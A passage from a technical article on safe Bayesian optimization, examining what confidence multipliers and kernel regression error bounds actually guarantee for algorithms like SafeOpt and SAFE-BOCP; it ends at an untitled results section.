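| Chance of any violation in 50 queries, at most | no limit | 6.7% | 0.16% |

The last row holds because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. For β = 2 the expected number can be above 1, so this gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation during the run. A user who wants at most a 1 percent chance of any violation in 50 queries needs a β of about 3.5.

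These limits are pessimistic for most runs, since many queries pass the test by a wide margin. An input with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.3 is 3.3 standard deviations above a threshold of 0, so its chance of being unsafe is 0.04 percent. The user can better estimate the expected number of violations by adding up these chances, Φ((h − μ)/σ), as the run proceeds.

The limit needs a small correction because f is no longer an arbitrary draw from the GP once the user knows that the seed is safe. If a fraction q of all draws have a safe seed, the expected number of violations among those draws is at most T·Φ(−β)/q. With one seed, a prior mean of 0 and a threshold of 0, q is one half, so the limit at most doubles.

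An error in the model can matter much more. Suppose the true noise has twice the standard deviation that the user assumed. At an input with many repeated trials, the prediction error is typically twice as large as σ suggests, so β = 2 gives only the protection that β = 1 would give if the assumed noise were correct. The chance that the true value falls below the lower bound rises from 2.3 to 16 percent.

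### Why adaptive choices do no harm here

For a fixed function, the theorem's multiplier grows because the algorithm chooses inputs based on noisy results. If f is instead drawn from a GP, Srinivas and colleagues rule out this problem in one line of a proof. The algorithm uses only the data to choose its next input, so once the measurements are given, the choice adds no information about f, and the 2.3 percent applies to whichever input it picks.

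An example shows how much this depends on f being a draw. Take 1,000 inputs that are unrelated under the kernel, with a prior variance of 1 and λ = 1. Someone measures each input once and then selects the one with the highest measurement. (No safe algorithm would sample this way, but the example isolates the effect of selection.)

If the true values are draws from the GP, the highest of the 1,000 measurements is about 4.6. GP regression halves it, so μ is 2.3 and the lower bound with β = 2 is about 0.9. The true value lies below that bound in only 2.3 percent of cases, even though this input had the highest measurement, because the regression corrects for luck by pulling the estimate toward zero.

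If the true function is zero everywhere, the highest measurement is pure noise, about 3.2, and the lower bound there is about 0.2. In roughly 90 percent of such experiments, the lower bound at the selected input is above the true value.

These results are consistent because 2.3 percent is an average over all functions that the GP might produce, and a function that is zero at 1,000 unrelated inputs is an extremely unusual draw. The owner of a single machine has only one function, which may be an unlucky one, as the very uneven failure counts in the coverage tests showed. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues set aside the probabilistic approach for a similar reason. Robust control needs a set that contains the one true system, whatever that system is.

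### Guarantees for one round at a time

Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote that a constant multiplier β "roughly" limits the failure probability per iteration. The limit holds exactly when the safety function is a draw from the GP and there is only one safety constraint. With several constraints, the failure probabilities add up, so four constraints with β = 2 allow a failure probability of up to 9 percent per iteration.

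*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) explicitly aims for a per-round guarantee. Under its theorem "Per-iteration safety", in any given round, with confidence at least 1 − κ, the next parameters satisfy every constraint with probability at least 1 − ν, where the user chooses κ and ν. The proof uses lower bounds that hold at all inputs at once, so the algorithm can choose any of those inputs, but it does not require the bounds to hold in all rounds at once. With ν = 0.01, the probability of a violation in at least one of 50 rounds could therefore be as high as 50 percent, even without counting κ.

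A per-round guarantee can also be very weak. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) derives a β for "step-wise probabilistic safety" and uses the upper confidence bound, instead of the lower one, to decide which inputs count as safe. The paper allows this when the probability threshold is below 0.5. Under the GP model, for example, an input is safe with probability at least 0.4 if μ + 0.25σ ≥ h, which is a condition on an upper bound. "Safe with high probability at each step" therefore means little without the probability and the number of steps.

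### Safe sets that keep old members

The limit on expected violations requires a fresh test before every query. The direct version performs this test, but the original SafeOpt never removes an input from the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the proofs require a safe set that does not shrink. Under uniform coverage this is harmless, because every lower bound the algorithm has computed is correct. With only a per-query guarantee, a lower bound can be wrong, and an unsafe input admitted because of it can stay in the safe set.

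Suppose that h = 0 and β = 2, and that in round 3 an input has μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.4. Its lower bound is 0.1, so it enters the safe set. By round 10, nearby trials have lowered μ to 0.1 and σ to 0.2, and the input now has a 31 percent chance of being unsafe. The direct version would drop it, because its lower bound is now −0.3, but the original algorithm still counts it as safe.

A constant multiplier still carries the weaker guarantee that an input has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe when it first passes the test. On average, then, at most 2.3 percent of the inputs that ever pass are unsafe, or about 14 out of 600. The limit of 1.14 violations in 50 queries no longer applies, because the algorithm uses later data to choose its queries and may choose those 14. SafeOpt's preference for wide intervals offers some protection. In the example, the intersected interval runs only from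 0.1 to 0.5, so SafeOpt is less likely to query that input, but no theorem shows that this preference limits the number of violations.

The Lipschitz extension introduces another risk because it assumes that the Lipschitz constant L is correct and that the lower bound at the neighbouring safe input is current. If both assumptions hold, the 2.3 percent limit still applies to the new input, because that input can be unsafe only if the neighbour's value lies below its lower bound.

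However, no L is certain to bound the slope of a GP draw. Srinivas and colleagues assume only that the probability of a slope above L falls rapidly as L increases. For a squared exponential kernel on an interval ten lengthscales long, L could be set to three times the standard deviation of the slope. Up to about 6 percent of draws would then be steeper than L somewhere, based on the expected number of times the slope crosses that level. The user has to add this probability to the failure probability of the run. For the roughest common Matérn kernel, with ν = 1/2, draws are differentiable almost nowhere, so no value of L is correct.

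For a GP draw, the direct version therefore has the better safety guarantee when β is constant, though its theory of exploration is weaker.

### Covering every input in every round

Uniform coverage is much harder to guarantee than the safety of 50 queries. With 1,000 inputs and 100 rounds, 100,000 lower bounds must all hold. The union bound adds up their failure probabilities, so the total is at most 5 percent if each bound fails with a probability of at most 5 in 10 million. That requires a β of about 4.9.

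Srinivas and colleagues use the same idea for runs of unlimited length. Their multiplier satisfies

βₜ² = 2 ln( |D| π² t² / (6δ) ),

where |D| is the number of inputs. Because the total failure probability has to cover infinitely many rounds, each later round gets a smaller share, and β grows with t. For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, it starts at 4.6 and reaches 6.3 in round 100. It exceeds 4.9 partly because it also covers the upper bounds and uses a simpler estimate of the normal tail.

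For a GP draw, the direct version does not need uniform coverage. If only the 100 inputs it queries have to be safe, with a total failure probability of 5 percent, a β of 3.3 is enough. The larger value of 4.9 is needed only if the bounds must also be correct at inputs the algorithm never queries.

A multiplier of 4.9 is pessimistic even for full coverage. The union bound is exact only if no two lower bounds ever fail together, but the bounds at neighbouring inputs tend to do so. On the interval from 0 to 1 with a lengthscale of 0.2, adjacent points of a 1,000-point grid have a correlation above 0.9999 under the squared exponential kernel. If the function lies below its lower bound at one point, it almost certainly does so at the next.

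Before the first trial, the union bound over the 1,000 grid points requires a β of 3.9 to keep the probability of a failure at or below 5 percent. A calculation based on the expected number of times a random draw crosses the bound gives 2.4, however fine the grid is. This second value rises once there are data, because the error relative to σ then varies faster from input to input. The bounds of successive rounds are also closely related, since a new trial hardly changes predictions far away from it. A failure in round 10 often persists in round 11, and the union bound counts it twice.

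Srinivas and colleagues ran their optimization algorithm on actual GP draws with this kernel, lengthscale and grid, and it performed better when they divided their β² by 5. With their δ of 0.1, this reduces the multiplier over 1,000 rounds from 4.4–6.9 to 2.0–3.1, close to the constants that later became common. But they were trying to collect more reward and had no safety constraint, so the result is not evidence that such multipliers are safe.

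### A draw from the GP has no useful norm bound

For the usual kernels on a continuous domain, a user cannot rely on both theories at once by treating f as a GP draw that also satisfies a norm bound. Srinivas and colleagues point out that such a draw has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, because it is rougher than any function in the RKHS. Their theorem for GP draws and their theorem for functions with a bounded norm each cover functions that the other does not.

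On a finite grid the norm is finite but large. The squared norm of a draw follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs, so its average equals the number of inputs. A draw typically has a norm of about 32 on a 1,000-point grid and 100 on a 10,000-point grid. On the 1,000-point grid, the fixed-function theorem would then require a β above 32, while the union bound requires 4.9.

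A function with a norm of 2 on the 1,000-point grid is far smoother than almost any draw, so an average over draws gives little information about it. The user therefore has to decide which assumption should justify the constant.

### The norm that a constant implies

For a fixed function, the computable form of the safety theorem gives a sufficient β for a given norm bound. Solving it for the norm shows which functions a constant covers. After t trials, the largest norm is

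β − (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

If the user enters the true noise level, so that R = √λ, and sets δ = 0.01, the noise term starts at 3.03. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 1, the theorem covers the following norms:

| β | Before the first trial | After 10 trials at one input | After 50 random trials on ten lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | none |
| 3 | none | none | none |
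| 4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | none |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.59 | 0.10 |

The last column uses the log-determinant of the squared exponential kernel from the earlier worked example. A constant of 3 is only slightly too small at the start, and would cover the zero function if δ were 1.1 percent. A constant of 2 covers the zero function only if δ is at least 13.5 percent.

Since k(x, x) = 1, a function with norm below 1 stays less than one prior standard deviation from zero at every input. Under the GP prior, 32 percent of draws exceed this limit at any given input. At δ = 0.01, a constant of 4 therefore covers only functions that are unusually flat under the user's own prior.

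The coverage also lasts for only a limited number of trials. For a function with a norm of 0.5 and β = 4, it lasts 19 trials if the algorithm keeps measuring the same input, but only four if the inputs are unrelated. With λ = 0.01, a noise level of one tenth of the prior standard deviation, the same constant covers no function after nine trials, whichever inputs the algorithm measures.

The theorem shows only that its value of β is sufficient, so a smaller value might also work, but β = 2 fails at δ = 0.01. Suppose f is zero and we measure one input many times, with normal noise of variance λ. The error divided by σ is then close to a standard normal variable, so its absolute value exceeds 2 with a probability of about 4.6 percent, above the 1 percent that δ allows. This example uses no adaptive sampling, and f has the smallest possible norm. Hu and Simchi-Levi also use a design fixed in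 advance to show that the ln(1/δ) part of the multiplier is unavoidable in the worst case.

If the trials at this input never end, the error divided by σ will eventually exceed any constant multiplier. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on sums of random variables, although for moderately large constants it may take astronomically long. After many trials σ is tiny, so the interval misses f(x) by very little, and an input clearly below the threshold will still look unsafe. A constant can therefore lose uniform coverage over an unlimited run without causing a violation.

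The user can cover more functions by overstating the noise. If √λ is twice R, the noise term starts at 1.52, and constants of 2, 3 and 4 cover norms of up to 0.48, 1.48 and 2.48 before the first trial. Overstating the noise also increases σ, which widens the intervals and slows exploration.

A pointwise guarantee also holds for a fixed function if the user chooses all inputs before seeing any measurements. With normal noise, the probability that f(x) lies below its lower bound is at most Φ(−(β − ‖f‖)√λ/R) if β > ‖f‖. When R = √λ, this simplifies to Φ(−(β − ‖f‖)), so for a norm of 1, multipliers of 2, 3 and 4 give failure probabilities of at most 16, 2.3 and 0.13 percent. The guarantee doesn't apply to SafeOpt, because it chooses its inputs based on earlier measurements.

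### Without noise, β = 2 means a norm of at most 2

When measurements are exact, the required multiplier is the norm bound B for the whole run, so a constant is appropriate. The guarantee then has no failure probability. Adaptive choices don't change this, because there is no noise for them to depend on.

Without noise, using β = 2 amounts to claiming that the function's norm is at most 2. If the norm could be larger, some permitted function would lie outside the interval at any input with positive σ. A particular function with a norm of 10 may still stay inside, but the user would have no general reason to expect that.

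Exact data can also refute the claim. The norm of the posterior mean, √(yᵀK⁻¹y), can never exceed the norm of f. Suppose that two trials return +1 and −1 at inputs with a kernel value of 0.9. The norm of the posterior mean is then about 4.5, so the norm of f is at least that large and β = 2 is no longer justified. The user can repeat this check after every trial with very little computation. Passing the check does not confirm the constant, since the function may be more complex where there are no data, and the refutation may come only after an unsafe trial.

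Systems with very little noise come close to this case if λ is well above the true noise variance. With R/√λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β = 2 is large enough for norms of up to 1.7 before the first trial, and the noise term grows slowly. This is the most favourable setting for a constant multiplier when f is fixed.

### Are the guarantees lost?

Fiedler and colleagues are right about SafeOpt's own theorem, because constants of 2 and 3 do not meet its condition when R = √λ and δ = 0.01. A paper that runs its experiment with β = 2 in that setting therefore cannot cite the theorem as a guarantee for the experiment.

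"All" is too strong if it covers every possible guarantee. The limit on expected violations is also a theorem, and it doesn't require the multiplier to grow. Stenger and colleagues' "often" is more accurate, because a constant that exceeds the required value throughout a short run satisfies even the original theorem.

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues also objected that it is unclear how to derive a constant from real-world properties, whereas the failure probability, the noise level and the norm bound each have a clear meaning. If the function is a draw from a GP, a user who accepts v expected violations in T queries can set the constant to β = Φ⁻¹(1 − v/T), which gives 2.9 for v = 0.1 and T = 50. But the objection then applies to the kernel, because the user has to believe that the machine's performance function is a typical draw from the chosen GP. That belief is hardly easier to derive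 from engineering knowledge than a norm bound is.

### What "cautious" can mean

Stenger and colleagues write that a constant multiplier may still yield useful "cautious" behaviour. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues used the same word for methods designed to explore carefully without strictly ruling out violations. They distinguished these from methods that accept a few crashes and from SafeOpt, which has a hard safety constraint.

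The label "cautious" fits a constant multiplier because the user can make the algorithm more careful by raising β. But it does not specify how many violations to expect. It applies equally to β = 2 and β = 4, although the bounds on expected violations for a GP draw differ by a factor of about 700.

A failure budget would be more informative. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that allow a limited number of constraint violations and place them between safe and constrained Bayesian optimization. Under the GP assumption, a constant multiplier gives a similar limit, but only on average. An engineer tuning a robot that survives most falls might accept β = 2, which allows up to 1.14 expected violations in 50 trials. If a single violation would destroy the robot, the engineer needs a limit on the chance of any violation, and β = 2 gives none over those 50 trials.

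## Tighter bounds and what they still assume

For a fixed function, constants such as 2 and 3 have little or no guarantee, while the log-determinant formula often gives a multiplier so large that SafeOpt barely explores. Part of that multiplier is unnecessary. With B = 2 and k(x, x) = 1, no permitted function exceeds 2 anywhere. Yet for R = 0.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives an interval of 3.5 on each side of zero before the first trial. The extra 1.5 allows for measurement noise, though there are no measurements yet. Several newer bounds remove some of this excess and still cover every function with norm at most B.

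### The lowest value that the data allow

Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, do without a multiplier. They assume that no measurement is off by more than a known amount m, and they compute the lowest value at x among all functions that fit the data:

ℓ(x) = min { f(x) : ‖f‖ ≤ B and |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ m for every trial i }.

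The upper bound is the corresponding maximum. The search runs over infinitely many functions, but Scharnhorst and colleagues prove that only each function's values at x and at the tried inputs matter. After trials at t different inputs, the problem becomes a convex program with t + 1 unknowns and the same solution.

This bound has no failure probability. The true function meets all the constraints by assumption, so ℓ(x) ≤ f(x) however the algorithm chose its inputs. The errors may depend on each other or even be a constant bias, which GP regression would fit as part of the function. Each new measurement adds a constraint, so the lower bound never decreases. The original SafeOpt has to intersect its intervals to ensure that its lower bound never decreases.

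At a tried input, the interval is at most 2m wide. How much narrower it gets depends on how often the noise comes close to its limit. If someone measures one input 50 times with m = 0.5, and the errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the highest and lowest readings narrow the interval to about 0.04 on average, compared with 1.07 for the log-determinant formula with the settings above. If the errors never exceed 0.1 but the user still assumes m = 0.5, repeated measurements alone cannot narrow the interval below 0.8. The log-determinant interval keeps shrinking in both cases.

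The method also takes a lot of computation, because each lower bound requires solving a separate convex program. The quadrotor grid of 10,000 gain pairs would require solving 10,000 programs after every flight. Normal noise also has no largest value, so if a user estimates m from past data, a later measurement may lie so far out that no permitted function fits and the program has no solution. In that case, Scharnhorst and colleagues recommend increasing m.

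### A limit on the total noise

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, replace the separate limits with a single limit E on the sum of the squared errors, called the noise energy. This brings back an interval of the familiar form. For every λ > 0,

f(x) ≥ μ(x) − βσ(x), with β² = B² + E/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The first two terms add the assumed limits on the function and the noise. The last term subtracts the part of that total needed to produce the measurements.

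Since the inequality holds for every λ, the user can pick the λ that gives the highest lower bound at each input. Lahr and colleagues prove that this bound equals the lowest value any permitted function can take there. The user can therefore search over one number instead of solving the convex program, and the bound is valid even if the search stops early. The nominal noise variance becomes a tuning parameter that can differ between inputs. Where there are no data, the best λ is very large and the interval is ±B√k(x, x), which removes the waste in the opening example.

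Lahr and colleagues assume nothing about the noise distribution or how the inputs are chosen, so their bound holds for SafeOpt's adaptive trials. But they treat the noise as a function of the input, which rules out two different measurements at the same input. This is a problem because SafeOpt often repeats inputs. A simple fix is to add the trial number as an extra input coordinate that the kernel for f ignores.

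The user still has to find E. For normal noise with standard deviation R, the energy of 50 trials stays below 76R² with a probability of 99 percent, wherever the samples are taken. Because energy only accumulates, the same limit covers all earlier rounds. But it is very loose at the start, because it allows the first measurement to be off by 8.7R.

### A noise limit computed from the data

Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, had already derived a tighter limit for random noise. If someone guesses each measurement before it arrives, the guesses are unlikely to fit the measurements much better than the true function does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function's total squared error never exceeds that of the guesses by more than 2R² ln(1/δ). The proof uses the same kind of argument as that of the self-normalized inequality.

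Flynn and Reeb then average over guesses drawn from a GP, a technique called a martingale mixture. The result is a limit on the noise energy:

E = yᵀ(I + K/λ₀)⁻¹y + R² ln det(I + K/λ₀) + 2R² ln(1/δ).

The user fixes λ₀ in advance. Inserting this E into the formula of Lahr and colleagues with λ = λ₀ makes the terms containing y cancel, which leaves

β = √(B² + N²), where N = (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

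N is the noise part of the log-determinant formula, which gives β = B + N. The older proof adds the worst case for the function to the worst case for the noise. In the new one, both draw on a single budget. The assumptions are the same, including freely chosen adaptive inputs, and the computation is no harder. Flynn and Reeb prove that their multiplier is always smaller than the one from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. For B = 2, R = 0.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the values after 50 samples are:

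| Where the samples lie | B + N | √(B² + N²) |
|---|---|---|
| All at one input | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Random, on an interval ten lengthscales long | 4.45 | 3.2 |
| All at unrelated inputs | 5.3 | 3.9 |

The saving is at most 29 percent, and it is smaller when one part is much larger than the other. For the functions of norm 10 on which Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt, the multiplier after 100 samples falls from at least 14.3 to at least 10.9. It still grows with the determinant, as the known lower bound requires for some kernels.

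The tighter bound improves the guarantee for larger constants. With R = √λ and δ = 0.01, a constant of 4 covers norms of up to 2.6 before the first trial, compared with 0.97 under the older formula. After ten trials at one input, it covers norms of up to 2.1 instead of 0.59. Constants of 2 and 3 still cover no function, because N alone is already 3.03 before the first trial.

The user can get a tighter bound by searching over λ at each input while keeping the same E. This does not raise the failure probability, because all the resulting bounds hold whenever the same event occurs. Flynn and Reeb tried five values of λ, which made each step take a little under five times as long as with the single formula. Solving the problem exactly by convex programming took more than 15 seconds per step after 200 trials, while every other method took less than 0.02 seconds.

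They tested the bounds in an algorithm designed to maximize reward. Over 1,000 rounds with three input dimensions, a squared exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 0.5, the total reward lost was 137 with the thesis bound, 89 with the new formula and 32 with the search over λ. This is good evidence that the tighter intervals are useful, but the test had no safety constraint. The functions were also sums of 20 randomly placed kernel copies, a type for which few failures occurred in the 2021 coverage tests.

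### One multiplier for each source of error

All the intervals so far that use a single λ multiply the same σ by a number that includes the noise. This makes little sense far from the data, where σ is largest but the prediction hardly uses the measurements, so their noise hardly affects it.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the two errors. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the measurements with weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), and the posterior variance splits exactly into

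σ² = σ̃² + λ‖w‖².

Here σ̃ measures what the samples leave open about f, and ‖w‖ measures how strongly the prediction reacts to noise. The half-width of the interval is

Bσ̃(x) + bR‖w(x)‖ + Δ, with b = √( 2 ln(4πₜZ/δ) ).

Z is the number of grid points needed to cover the domain, πₜ = π²t²/6 spreads δ over all rounds, and Δ allows for inputs between grid points. The number b contains no determinant, so it grows only with the logarithms of the number of trials and the grid size.

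A single trial shows the effect. Suppose again that it returned y = 1, with k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01. Let B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and let the algorithm use a grid of 1,000 inputs, so that it needs no Δ. The half-widths at three inputs, including one column for noise that never exceeds 0.1, are:

| Kernel value with the tried input | B + N | √(B² + N²) | Flynn and Reeb, best λ | Teutsch and colleagues | Scharnhorst and colleagues, m = 0.1 |
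|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tried input itself) | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.54 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 5.69 | 4.20 | 1.89 | 2.04 | 1.78 |

Splitting the errors helps most away from the tried input, but here searching over λ helps even more. If the safety threshold is 0, only the hard noise limit gives a rigorous lower bound above it for the neighbour at kernel value 0.9, and that bound is 0.03. A heuristic constant of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.001, which would also admit the neighbour, but without a proof.

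### Inputs chosen from earlier results

Teutsch and colleagues' theorem does not cover SafeOpt, although they name safe Bayesian optimization as an application. They treat the inputs as fixed numbers, as they state in a footnote, and apply a standard tail bound to the weighted noise. That step needs constant weights w, but SafeOpt chooses its inputs adaptively, so its weights are not constant. A corollary allows noise whose distribution depends on earlier noise, but it still requires fixed inputs.

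No proof can extend the theorem to every kernel and every sampling rule. Since σ̃ ≤ σ and ‖w‖ ≤ σ/√λ, the theorem implies a single multiplier of B + bR/√λ, apart from the small term Δ. This multiplier grows only logarithmically, and Hu and Simchi-Levi constructed a kernel and a sampling rule for which any multiplier that grows this slowly eventually fails. SafeOpt's own sampling rule may not cause this failure, but nobody has proved that.

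A SafeOpt user who adopts this interval therefore loses uniform coverage, and with it the safety theorem. With adaptive inputs, the term Bσ̃ remains valid because it involves no noise, but the noise term becomes a heuristic, though it still depends on the noise level and the sample positions. The full guarantee holds for data collected according to a plan fixed in advance, such as random samples from a region already known to be safe.

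### The safe-control benchmark

Teutsch and colleagues first compared interval widths for up to 1,000 uniformly random samples in one to three dimensions, with δ = 0.001. Their interval was narrower on average than the log-determinant interval in every scenario with a squared exponential kernel, and the advantage grew with the dimension. A fixed-input bound that Fiedler and colleagues proposed in 2021 was up to 7.5 percent narrower when there were few samples, but its noise multiplier grows like √t, so it soon became the wider of the two.

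The size of the advantage over the log-determinant bound is doubtful, because the formula that Teutsch and colleagues print for that bound counts the log-determinant twice. The preprint by Fiedler and colleagues contains the same error. If Teutsch and colleagues ran the formula as printed, the noise term in the log-determinant bound was up to 41 percent too large. They also did not compare their interval with Flynn and Reeb's.

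The control test used a system with one state x, one input u and an unknown term f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x). At each state, the controller looked for an input that would keep the next state above 0.05x, even if f(x) was as low as its lower bound. The success rate was the share of 1,000 test states for which such an input existed. The log-determinant bound gave the lowest success rate of the three bounds throughout. The fixed-input bound of Fiedler and colleagues gave the highest rate while data were scarce, by less than 1.1 percent, but the new bound gave a higher rate as the number of samples rose toward 1,000.

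In a variant with skewed noise whose tails are heavier than sub-Gaussian, the version of the new bound for such noise ended at a success rate of 71.6 percent. Chowdhury and Gopalan's earlier bound for heavy-tailed noise never certified an input.

These rates measure how often the controller can act, not how often it violates the constraint. The benchmark also breaks the theorem's assumption that the norm of f is at most B. Teutsch and colleagues set B = 1 with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/0.005), but the norm of f is about 2.4. Two values of f are enough to show that the norm exceeds 1. The function is about 0.98 at x = 0.157 and −0.98 at x = −0.157, and the kernel value between these inputs is practically zero, so the norm must be at least 1.38. Comparing the three bounds is still informative because they all used the same B, but none was guaranteed to hold for this function. With a correct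 B, all three would have certified fewer states.

The proof has a smaller flaw in the term Δ. One step assumes that the matrix (K + λI)⁻¹ never enlarges a vector, which can fail for λ below 1. Correcting this has little effect. In the one-dimensional width test with noise limit 0.1, it would raise the value of Δ at 1,000 samples from 0.001 to about 0.003.

### The bounds compared

Every bound in this table also needs the right kernel and a norm bound B.

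| Bound | Noise assumption | Valid for adaptive inputs | Computing cost | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant formula | Sub-Gaussian, known R | Yes | Running total | β = 4.45 after 50 random samples |
| Flynn and Reeb, single formula | Sub-Gaussian, known R | Yes | Running total | β = 3.2 for the same data |
| Flynn and Reeb, search over λ | Sub-Gaussian, known R | Yes | Just under five times the single formula, for five values of λ | Never wider than the single formula if λ₀ is among the values |
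| Scharnhorst and colleagues | Each error at most m | Yes | One convex program per bound | At most 2m at tried inputs |
| Lahr and colleagues | Total energy at most E | Yes | One-dimensional search per bound | Narrowest possible under its assumptions |
| Teutsch and colleagues | Sub-Gaussian, with versions for bounded and heavier-tailed noise | No | Closed formula | Narrower than the log-determinant interval in the tests with a squared exponential kernel |

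For SafeOpt with random noise, Flynn and Reeb's bound is the natural choice because it can replace the log-determinant formula without new assumptions. The hard limit of Scharnhorst and colleagues is attractive when the sensor's maximum error is known and the grid is small.

### From a guessed β to a guessed B

Users can check the noise limit to some extent before exploring, because they can safely repeat a trial at the seed. The kernel is harder to check, and the 2021 tests with wrong lengthscales showed how a mistake there can undermine coverage. No theorem will remove the need for the norm bound B or a similar restriction, because without one, data at other inputs place no limit on f(x). Scharnhorst and colleagues point out that, for kernels like the squared exponential, some function in the RKHS fits any finite data set and still takes an arbitrarily large value at an untried input.

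Solved for the norm limit, the log-determinant formula gives B = β − N, and Flynn and Reeb's formula gives B = √(β² − N²). For a given data set, choosing β therefore amounts to choosing B. As data accumulate, a user who keeps β fixed implicitly claims a smaller and smaller limit on the norm, as in the example of β = 4 above, although nothing about the machine has changed. If the user fixes B instead, the claim stays the same throughout the run and β adjusts.

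An engineer can also judge B by the limits it places on the function. If the kernel has prior standard deviation κ, the function stays between −Bκ and Bκ. For the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale l, the function's slope cannot exceed Bκ/l. If the engineer knows that performance can change faster than this, B is too small.

B can pass both checks and still be too small, because the norm also grows with the number of separate bumps. A function with ten bumps of height 1, far enough apart to be unrelated under the kernel, has a norm of about 3.2 when κ = 1. In the control benchmark, B = 1 would have passed a check of the function's height, even though the true norm was 2.4.

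Tighter bounds make an error in B more dangerous. Without noise, the formula of Lahr and colleagues becomes β = √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y) as λ goes to zero. If the data require a norm of at least 1.9 and the user assumes B = 2, the multiplier is 0.62. If the true norm is 2.5, the user needs a multiplier of 1.62. The older multiplier, β = B = 2, would still have covered this function. The looseness of the older formulas has partly protected users against a wrong B, so a user who switches to a tight formula should choose B more generously.

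Moving from β to B is still progress, because colleagues can dispute a stated B and data can refute it. If β² comes out negative in the formula of Lahr and colleagues, no function and noise within the assumed limits could have produced the measurements. A constant β can't be tested this way unless someone first translates it into a norm. Flynn and Reeb hope to estimate the norm from data in future work, but they acknowledge that good upper limits on it are often unavailable in practice. Without such limits, a rigorous formula can fail without warning, just as a constant can. This happened when Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a B of 2.5 on functions of norm 10.

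## Setting the multiplier by feedback, or taking safety out of its hands

Every multiplier so far depends on what the user assumed before the first trial. An unsafe trial is good evidence that a constant β or a norm bound B was too small, but it changes neither. One remedy is to let unsafe trials correct β during the run. Another is to determine the safe set without β, so that a poor choice of β can slow the search but not cause a violation.

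### Raising β after a violation

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, take the first route. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction, a technique that widens a model's intervals after they fail and narrows them while they hold. The user chooses the number of trials T and the share α of them that may be unsafe. The algorithm keeps a running score e, the excess, and updates it after each trial:

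eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η(vₜ − a).

Here vₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is an internal target somewhat below α:

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η) / (T − 1).

The next multiplier is β = Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2), where c is the score e clipped to the range [0, 1]. A score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. A score of 0 or less gives β = 0, and a score of 1 or more gives an infinite β, which leaves only the seeds in the safe set.

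Take T = 50, α = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting score of 0.95. Then a is 0.081, so a safe trial lowers the score by 0.16 and an unsafe one raises it by 1.84. Suppose that the third trial is unsafe:

| Round | Score e | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | safe |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.25 | safe |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.89 | unsafe |
| 4 | 2.46 | infinite | safe (seed) |
| 5 to 13 | 2.30 to 1.003 | infinite | safe (seed) |
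| 14 | 0.84 | 1.41 | |

After the violation, the algorithm repeats the seed for ten rounds before it explores again. If the third trial and the next three had been safe, β would have reached 0 in round 7. The algorithm would then have accepted any input whose predicted mean was at the threshold, and under the GP model such an input is unsafe half the time. SAFE-BOCP lowers β over a long safe run, whereas the theorems for a fixed function require β to grow.

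### A limit on the share of unsafe trials

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates, which shows that the number of violations in T trials is aT + (eₜ₊₁ − e₁)/η, where eₜ₊₁ is the score after trial T. The score cannot rise far above 1, because at 1 or higher only the seeds remain, and they are safe. It therefore stays below 1 + η(1 − a), and comes closest to that limit when an unsafe trial follows a score just below 1. With the formula for a, this gives at most αT violations, or five in the example.

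The proof uses no kernel, norm or Lipschitz constant. If measurements are exact, the limit holds with certainty for every function. But the proof requires that the seeds are safe and that the user learns after each trial whether it was unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues say the theorem covers any α above 0, but the proof works only if a is positive, which requires αT to exceed 1. The algorithm itself needs this restriction because its first multiplier is finite, so the first trial outside the seed set may be unsafe. With T = 50, that one violation is 2 percent of the run. SAFE-BOCP therefore cannot guarantee zero violations. If the user sets αT to 1.5, which allows one violation, the algorithm in the example returns to the seed after its first unsafe trial and stays there until the end.

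The limit applies to the run as a whole, so violations can cluster. In the example, the score is about −6.4 after 45 safe trials, and four unsafe trials in a row could follow, with β = 0 before each. The limit also does not cover the algorithm's final recommendation, which comes from a safe set computed with the last β, and this may also be 0. A cautious user would recommend only a setting that a trial has already shown to be safe.

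Noisy measurements make it harder to recognize a violation. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe unless its measurement exceeds the threshold by at least a set margin. For 25 trials, normal noise and a failure probability of 10 percent, the margin is 2.6 noise standard deviations. With probability at least 90 percent, every truly unsafe trial is then counted as unsafe, and the share of violations stays within α. However, a seed close to the threshold can be counted as unsafe repeatedly. This keeps β infinite, which is safe but ends the exploration.

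### What the feedback achieved in tests

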